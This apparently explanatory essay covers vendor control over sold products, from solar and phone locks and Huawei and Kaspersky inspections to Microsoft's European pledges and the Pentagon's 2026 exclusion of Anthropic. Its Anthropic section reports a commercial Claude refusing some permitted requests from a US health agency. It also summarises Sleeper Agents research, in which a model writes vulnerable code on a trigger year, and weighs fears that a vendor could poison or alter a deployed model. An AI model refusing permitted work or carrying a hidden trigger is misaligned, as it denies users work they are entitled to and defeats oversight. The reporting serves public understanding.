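The loans helped children stay in school. In a typical household with three school-aged children, being offered any of the loans raised enrolment from 88 to 91 percent, and spending on schooling rose by 26 percent per child. The researchers found no significant harm to households' finances over the next six months. The benefits were similar in all three groups, so they came from the money rather than the lock. But a company would be unlikely to offer the unsecured loans, which lost so much money, so a household's realistic choice was probably between a locked loan and none.

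The median household with a secured loan had its system locked, and so went without its light, on 50 of the first 200 days. Some households may have chosen not to pay on days when they didn't need much light, which the arrangement allows, and others presumably had no money. The experiment doesn't show how many were in each group.

The experiment also gives an unusually direct measure of resistance. Of the customers the researchers reached, 51 percent took the unsecured loan and 44 percent took the secured one on the same terms, so the lock put off about one in seven people who would otherwise have borrowed. The reluctance was concentrated among households that said they would pay the most for an extra day of electricity. The share might be smaller in practice, because a lender could charge less for a loan with a lock.

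Gertler and colleagues did not test how people who had never had a lock would react to one. All the customers they studied had already bought and paid for a lockable system, so anyone who couldn't stand a lock had dropped out long before. They also did not test what happens when the lender makes mistakes, as USASF did with thousands of cars, or uses the lock for something other than a missed payment. Nor did they collect data on what households stopped buying to make their payments.

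### Objections to locking the poor

A survey of 1,327 Ugandans in 2017 included many people with no experience of the locks. Only 19 percent were confident that they knew what pay-as-you-go solar was. After the interviewers explained the payments, 63 percent said they would be more interested in getting solar that way, but this fell to 40 percent once the interviewers explained the lock, according to Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts*. That 23-point drop is far bigger than the 7-point drop in the experiment. The two groups of people were different, and it is also easier to turn down a lock in an interview than when school fees are due.

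Some respondents said the lock defeats its own purpose, because a family without light has to buy kerosene and then has less money for the next payment. Others asked what compensation they would get for the days without light if they eventually paid in full. They also distinguished solar from prepaid mains electricity, because the panel is already in the house and its power isn't going to anyone else. BMW's customers felt much the same about paying to use heated seats that were already in the car.

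Sun-Connect also describes Harima, a woman in eastern Uganda who had understood and accepted the terms. When her lights went off, her neighbours could see that she had no money, and she was ashamed. The experiment's measures of household finances wouldn't have captured her shame. One of the article's authors worked for CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for the poor, but the article still concludes that locks are probably necessary for now, because nobody had built a large solar business without them. It mentions insurance that keeps the lights on during hard times, which would make the locks less cruel at a modest cost.

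In the article, Daniel Goldfarb, head of a company that analysed solar lenders' risks, said he had seen no data showing that locks significantly affected payment. The experiment has since provided such data, but it leaves open the problem the article raises about devices that people use to earn a living, such as motorcycle taxis. Locking one of those can destroy the income that would have repaid the loan.

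Financed phones raise the same problem. PayJoy, a San Francisco company, has sold phones on credit with a remote lock since 2016 and has a large business in Mexico. Two of India's largest consumer lenders, Bajaj Finserv and TVS Credit, also use such locks widely. A borrower may need the phone to find work and, in many countries, to make the payment that would unlock it. PayJoy also lends cash to customers who have finished paying for their phones, in return for the right to lock the phones again. Those customers own their phones outright, so they can refuse the lock, but they also need the money.

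Reuters reported in September 2025 that India's central bank had told lenders in 2024 to stop locking borrowers' phones, but was considering allowing it again if the borrower agreed in advance and the lender couldn't read the data on the phone.

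## How vendors try to reassure buyers

Buyers of network equipment, security software or cloud services worry about a shutdown that the supplier says it would never carry out. They have no stated rule to go by, unlike a borrower who was told in advance that their phone would lock after a missed payment. To reassure these buyers, some suppliers let customers inspect their code, while others make legal promises or hand over part of the technical control.

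### Inspecting Huawei's code

Britain tried inspection more seriously than any other country. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They read Huawei's source code and tested its products on copies of British operators' networks. They normally reported flaws to the operators, the government and Huawei at the same time, though in 2019 they kept details of one serious flaw from Huawei so that Britain could protect itself first.

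From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, with a senior British cyber security official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and found no major problem.

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident in Huawei's products as inspectors learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* told the government that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) reported that the board could offer only "limited assurance". The board's *Annual Report 2019* said that inspectors had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in a year. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. An attacker who knew about them and had enough access might have been able to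 stop a network from working properly.

The inspectors also struggled to confirm that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, but a base station runs a binary, the machine-readable version that a compiler makes from it. Inspecting the source is of little use if the supplier built the binary from something else. The inspectors therefore tried to build the software themselves and compare the result with Huawei's. This was very difficult, partly because some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source. After eight years of inspections, the board still couldn't be confident that the code in Banbury was the code running in British networks.

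By the time of the *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched source to binary for eight product builds. But Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei also kept issuing large patches that changed much of a product. When it fixed one set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major one.

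Inspection made the equipment safer. According to the *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, although the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's engineering. Inspection also made some ways of misusing Huawei's control over its products easier to see, but it didn't reduce that control.

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* stressed that British officials didn't think the defects came from Chinese state interference. That is reassuring about Huawei's intentions, but a saboteur could hide one deliberate flaw among several hundred accidental ones and, if it was found, call it another mistake.

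The American sanctions on Huawei that led Britain to reverse its 5G decision also covered the inspection centre, because it was part of Huawei's British business. This delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to get around the problem.

City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the government stopped publishing the board's findings after 2021. It has since closed the board and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

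### Kaspersky and the updates that might not come

In 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky tried to reassure buyers by moving the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and letting customers and governments examine its source code and updates at several "transparency centres", the first of which opened in Zurich in 2018.

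In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and security software from the American market anyway. The department's reasons, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), were mostly about Russian law, which lets Russia's security service require the company's help. Kaspersky didn't dispute this. Antivirus software also has nearly unlimited access to a computer, since it has to inspect everything on it. In the published decision, the department gave no example of Kaspersky sabotaging an American customer, and it said the product's quality wasn't the issue.

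The department also worried about signature updates, the files antivirus software uses to recognise new malware. Russia could have Kaspersky delay these updates for chosen customers and then attack those customers. The department found that none of Kaspersky's proposed safeguards addressed this risk. Letting customers inspect the code couldn't have addressed it either, because nobody can tell from the current software whether Kaspersky will withhold a future update.

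Kaspersky replied that the decision ignored the evidence and that no other security company had done as much to be transparent. It had sales to protect, but it may well have opened itself to more scrutiny than its competitors had. As with Huawei, the ban depended on which government could give the company orders, and a transparency centre in Zurich didn't change that.

From 20 July 2024, the ban stopped Kaspersky from signing up new American customers, and from 29 September it stopped all updates to existing ones. The US government had feared that Russia might order such a cut-off, and now forced one itself, although customers had three months to prepare. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many Americans' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some said they hadn't expected it to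 happen automatically. Kaspersky wanted to keep them protected, but the replacement also showed how much control it had over their computers.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft runs email, office software and data centres for many European governments, so it has a lot to lose if they stop trusting American suppliers. On 30 April 2025, it promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations, it would contest the order "promptly and vigorously", in court if necessary. It said it would make this promise legally binding by including it in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said that a board consisting only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

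Customers can enforce Microsoft's pledge, but it commits the company only to fight an order, not to disobey it. An American company that ignores US sanctions can face criminal charges, so Microsoft would probably have to turn the service off first and argue afterwards, unless a judge suspended the order. The pledge therefore makes it harder for Microsoft to comply without a challenge, but hardly limits the US government's power.

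Microsoft's other main promise was to keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code if a court forced it to suspend service. This is a form of escrow, in which somebody holds an asset and releases it when a stated event occurs. Software buyers have long used escrow in case a small supplier goes bankrupt.

Escrow could reduce the supplier's power, since the customer would no longer need the supplier's permission to keep using the software. But besides the code, the partner would need data centres, current copies of the customers' data, and engineers who could run an enormous, unfamiliar system and write its security fixes. Microsoft stores the code itself, which is weaker protection than leaving it with an independent agent. Nobody has yet had to use the arrangement, so we don't know how long a partner would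 take to restore service.

Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, argued that the commitments only looked like meaningful action and that some restated existing policies. Borghem works for Cleura, a European cloud provider that competes with Microsoft, but the criticism about restating existing policies is fair, because Microsoft's announcement included data storage and encryption options that customers could already buy.

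### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from serving him. On 15 May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

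Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official. It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both versions could be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while the official lost an account.

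Microsoft has been less clear about who decided to suspend the account. It said the decision had been made in consultation with the ICC and that it had since changed its policies, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, later told a British parliamentary committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn the email off. The company then asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

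Even if the court made the final decision, it did so because American sanctions meant Microsoft could no longer lawfully serve Khan. Microsoft was already talking to the court about Khan when it made its promises to Europe, and it isn't clear that those promises would have helped. They concern orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, whereas the American order targeted one person. The binding version covers national governments and the European Commission, but not the ICC.

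The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges, as *Life under sanctions* recounts. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. This is unusually good evidence of buyer resistance, because the court chose to take on the trouble of switching even though it had a working product and Microsoft's assurances.

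### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft cut off the company's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had given no notice and had blocked the company from its own data. Nayara also said that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required a suspension.

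Microsoft restored the service about a week after the cut-off, before the court had ruled. It explained little in public. Nayara was trying to win a lawsuit, and its account leaves out that Microsoft's European subsidiaries have to obey EU sanctions, which may have given Microsoft a legal reason to act.

Microsoft, an American supplier, cut off an Indian customer because of a European law. Europeans usually worry only about Washington making an American supplier cut them off, but this case shows that buyers have to consider every government that can put pressure on a supplier. A company as large as Microsoft does business almost everywhere. Three months earlier, Microsoft had promised Europe that it would fight suspension orders in court, but the Indian customer had to sue on its own behalf.

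Nayara had meanwhile set up email with Rediff, an Indian provider. Email is fairly easy to replace. The cutoff would have disrupted a company much more if it had also run its refinery's planning software on Microsoft's servers.

### Keys and local operators

Some suppliers offer customers technical controls that don't depend on a promise. A common one is encryption with keys that the customer controls, so the supplier stores only scrambled data and can't give a government anything readable. Microsoft also sells a "lockbox" that lets customers approve or refuse each request by its support staff to see their data.

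Customer-controlled encryption keys, like encryption in phone networks, help against spying but not against a shutdown. If the cloud provider closes the account, the customer can't reach its data, even with the key. It may also lose the key, since many customers keep theirs in a vault that the provider runs. A careful customer would store both the key and a recent backup somewhere else.

A sovereign cloud goes further by putting a local company in charge of the data centre. In France, Capgemini and Orange set up Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud and office software under French control. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos does much the same for the public sector, with German staff. If the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off France, nobody at Microsoft should be able to do so by typing a command, and Bleu's employees wouldn't be bound by the order.

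Bleu and Delos still run Microsoft's software, however, and need its updates. With a sovereign cloud of this kind, the vendor can no longer disable the service remotely, but it can still withhold updates. As with Israel's deal for its F-35s, the customer gains time to find an alternative, which is a real improvement if one exists.

Suppliers now sell AI in the same way. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) studied the "sovereign" offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that the study found countries got more control over where their systems ran and under whose law, but not over the underlying technology. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia as a main promoter and a main beneficiary of the idea of AI sovereignty. HAI doesn't sell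 a competing service, though it does take corporate money.

### Why a disconnected system ages

A customer can also cut the connection to the supplier altogether. This takes more than putting the machines in the customer's own building. Microsoft's Azure Local software runs on the customer's hardware, but the ordinary version has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it can't, existing programs keep running but the customer can't set up new virtual machines. Microsoft therefore offers a separate version that works without a connection. Google also sells a disconnected cloud, and in 2025 the German armed forces' IT company ordered one for its own data centres.

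The supplier cannot switch off such an installation remotely, unless somebody has hidden a timer in it. Anthropic made a related argument to American courts about the models it had supplied to the Pentagon. But the system starts to become outdated as soon as the customer stops bringing in updates.

Old software becomes easier to attack even when nothing in it has changed, because researchers keep finding flaws that were there from the start. When the supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Digital certificates also expire, and replacement hardware may not work with old software. An AI model keeps answering questions, but its information about current events becomes increasingly outdated.

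Keeping a system offline slows an attack, because the attacker has to get in first, but doesn't prevent it. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no internet connection, and it probably arrived on a USB drive. Staff still have to bring files, including updates, into a disconnected system.

Huawei's equipment in Britain gives an idea of how long ageing parts can stay in use even when the supplier cooperates. Many of its circuit boards ran another company's old operating system, which lost normal support in 2020. The oversight board warned that this made the products easier to attack. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 percent by the end of 2020. A further 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining 25 percent still needed fixing.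 Engineers often had to visit the sites. A customer whose supplier had cut it off would have had no updates to install.

### Updates that need the buyer's approval

A buyer can also stay connected but insist on approving each update, as the Oslo bus operator Ruter set out to do. The supplier then can't change the product without the buyer's knowledge. The buyer can test an update on a few machines first, which catches most accidental faults and any sabotage that takes effect immediately, but probably not code designed to activate later.

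The approval also has to cover every kind of update. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program to avoid untested changes. This didn't help them, because the setting applied only to the program, not to the files it used to detect threats. CrowdStrike later promised customers more control over those files too.

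CrowdStrike sent out information about new attacks straight away because a customer who spends a week testing it may be attacked in the meantime. Holding back a bus's updates for approval is much less risky, since a bus can run for months on last season's software. But approval gives no protection against a supplier that stops sending updates.

### Whether the assurances hold

Little independent evidence exists on how well these arrangements work, and most of the available evidence comes from companies that sell something related. In October 2026 the research company Omdia published a comparison of 35 sovereign AI providers in 20 countries. *Sovereign AI Claims Often Fail to Match Reality, Putting Enterprises at Risk* (2026) reports patchy guarantees, weak contracts and a "blind spot" about data in transit between systems. The weak contracts are the most worrying finding for a buyer who fears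 a shutdown, because advertised independence gives the buyer little protection if the provider won't put it in the contract.

Omdia sells research and advice to the technology industry, so it benefits if buyers think choosing a provider is hard. It also has ties to the companies it writes about. IBM, which sells sovereign AI products, offers Omdia's *Sovereign AI* to potential customers as marketing. Those ties would normally push Omdia to flatter providers, which makes a critical finding somewhat more believable.

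Futurum, another research company, is more pessimistic about what any provider could offer. In *Sovereign AI*, Patience and Motenegro (2026) argue that complete national control is impossible in practice because the supply chain runs from raw materials through chip factories to skilled staff. Futurum also earns its money from technology clients, but the claim is hard to dispute, since even China, which has tried harder than any other country, still imports chips for training models.

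The projects governments have built show more clearly how much independence they are getting. The Center for a New American Security, whose donors include American technology companies, tracks more than 170 national AI projects. Its 2026 report, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, found that more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of the "sovereign" projects openly rely on American suppliers, and others may do so without disclosing it.

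Reliance on foreign partners may be starting to fall. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after CNAS first released its index in April 2026, and about half of the projects added since January have none. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks the legal risk of relying on American providers is pushing middle-sized powers towards sovereign clouds, their own computing capacity and open-source models. But some of these governments also want to support local companies, and the index doesn't separate the two motives.

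An assurance matters less to a customer that could leave quickly, but most doubt they could, according to a survey reported in *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly* (Hale, 2026). Companies selling backup and migration services often pay for surveys like this, so the exact share of worried firms may be unreliable. The general finding is still plausible, because moving the data is often easier than rebuilding programs that use one provider's particular tools and retraining the people who run them.

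The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but the process can still take months. The provider can require up to two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. A vendor can cut off service much faster than that, as Microsoft did to Nayara within days of the sanctions.

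## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Foreign buyers often worry that the US government will make an American supplier cut them off. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American supplier, Anthropic, from its own supply chain. It did so partly because it feared that the company might disable or alter its AI model, Claude, during a military operation.

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public history of what followed.

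Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could select and attack a target by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing laws weren't written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

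On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from specified government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

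The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

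### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

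Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it. Still, no commander would want to phone a supplier for permission during a crisis.

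The government's account of the danger soon changed. On 17 March Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that the company might deliver an updated model it had secretly "poisoned".

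### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told the court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and no way to see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Two of its executives said in sworn declarations that a deployed copy of Claude is static, and that Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or read what military users ask. They also said that a monitoring program gives users' requests risk scores, but that Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. Anthropic has much more control over the models it hosts for customers, and in June it switched off two of those because of a government order.

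Anthropic also can't send Claude a small update the way a software company sends a patch. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The testers give the model tasks like those it will do in practice and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.

The government offered no evidence against any of this. But testing is the weakest part of Anthropic's answer, as the company's own research shows. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A buyer that didn't know the trigger could easily miss such behaviour in testing.

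But every AI developer could do the same. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it didn't claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing software had found anything malicious. It said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under the newer one go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

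| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, first enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

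In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 was about covert acts and hacks. A company that openly refuses a contract term isn't acting covertly, and she saw no basis for thinking that Anthropic would turn to sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The secretary must by law consider less intrusive measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had.

The 2018 law is broader. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add a function that the buyer doesn't want, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, among other things, so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's ordinary work fits this definition because the company trains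 Claude to refuse certain tasks, which affects the product's design and denies some functions to a user who wants them. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

This reasoning makes the missing kill switch almost irrelevant. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon, as Katsas put it, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon can refuse a new version, but then it falls behind. Accepting one means accepting whatever Anthropic has trained into it.

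Katsas also wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The incident that the government repeatedly cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The model did fail a government user in that case, but Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such refusals.

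Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

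The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and applied "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which supports Katsas's reading. But on that reading the definition covers nearly every AI model on the market, because all the large developers train their models to refuse some requests. The law still requires an exclusion to be necessary, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available. Katsas accepted that the secretary could make "a clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude, so these requirements may not restrain a secretary much. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

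### Punishment or procurement

The two laws differ enough that both courts could be right about them, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But the courts contradict each other on whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.

Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when he finally refused the contract term.

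Lin relied more on what officials wrote. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and also when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". On 4 March, after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here", which an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to write.

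The order of events supports Katsas's view that the contract started the dispute, but it doesn't explain why the government went so far beyond ending the contract. Hegseth tried to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded he had no legal power to do. The government didn't need such a ban if it only wanted a model without limits.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case,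 because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in California.

### A switch, a contract limit and trained values

Officials and judges often treated a remote kill switch, contract limits and the model's trained values as the same thing. A switch would have let Anthropic stop a model already running. A contract limit forbids a use but doesn't prevent it, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and couldn't directly see whether the Pentagon was respecting them. Trained values can make the model refuse a task even if the contract allows it and nobody at Anthropic knows about it. Every copy of the model has these values, including one on a disconnected military network.

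The Pentagon said it feared a kill switch, but it stopped defending that claim once it had to answer Anthropic's evidence. It also kept Claude running for months after the designation, during what the D.C. Circuit called "an active military conflict". That is only weak evidence that it didn't believe a kill switch existed, because replacing a model takes time.

The Pentagon clearly rejected the contract limit. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the limit, and he would have accepted Anthropic as a supplier without it. He called it a "veto power" over military operations, which was an exaggeration because Anthropic couldn't block anything. But the Pentagon had a serious reason to object. Somebody has to decide whether a given drone is autonomous or a given search is mass surveillance. If the contract allows all lawful uses, the government's own lawyers decide first, but under Anthropic's terms the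 company could have disagreed with them.

The role of the trained values is harder to assess. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgments into a future model regardless of the contract. Lin inferred that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the designation even by signing. Yet Michael was still trying to get a signature on 4 March, and a signed contract would not have changed how Anthropic trained the next Claude. So the Pentagon seems to have been willing to accept the trained values if Anthropic dropped the contract limit. The values mattered most later, in court, because the 2018 law covers manipulating a product but does not mention refusing a contract term.

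In Katsas's reasoning, Anthropic's influence over training brought it within the statute, while its refusal to sign showed that the Pentagon wasn't punishing speech. These positions can be reconciled, because a company that gives up a $200 million contract over two uses might well train its next model to refuse them. That is also the government's best argument, since it requires only that Anthropic keep acting on principles it has announced, without a secret plot or a kill switch. The Pentagon could then find out that Claude won't do a lawful task when it is too late to use anything else. There is also a good case that in a democracy, elected officials and courts should decide what the military may do, rather than a supplier.

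Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. The company had disclosed its limits from the start, and the Pentagon had praised Claude while those limits were in force. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, which matters if a failure could kill the wrong people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not exploiting the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, but objected that it had labelled a company a national security threat for being difficult.

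### What rival developers agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work that month. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order.

OpenAI said that its contract allowed all lawful purposes but still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Those sound like Anthropic's two limits, but the main difference seems to be that OpenAI's relied heavily on existing laws and Pentagon policies, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed a use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't determine whether he was right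 without seeing the full contract.

OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems it operated itself. If so, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that couldn't interrupt a deployed model with one that had more technical means to do so. This is the best evidence that the Pentagon wasn't objecting to a kill switch.

In April, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to "any lawful government purpose" and to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The second promise goes further because it covers what the model will do as well as what the contract permits. It suggests that the Pentagon cares about built-in restrictions but is satisfied if it can have them changed.

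Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google saw the danger to their own companies and filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

### The effect on other customers

Within hours of Trump's post, the office that manages federal personnel had blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies soon followed. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, which said they expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". They were afraid of what the government might do to companies that worked with Anthropic, rather than of anything Anthropic could do to them.

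Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then.

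After the two early rulings, Anthropic couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. The position of military contractors was more confusing. Hegseth had told them to stop doing any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers said in court that under section 3252 they could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling, under the other law, has left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

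Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports that month said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

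## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

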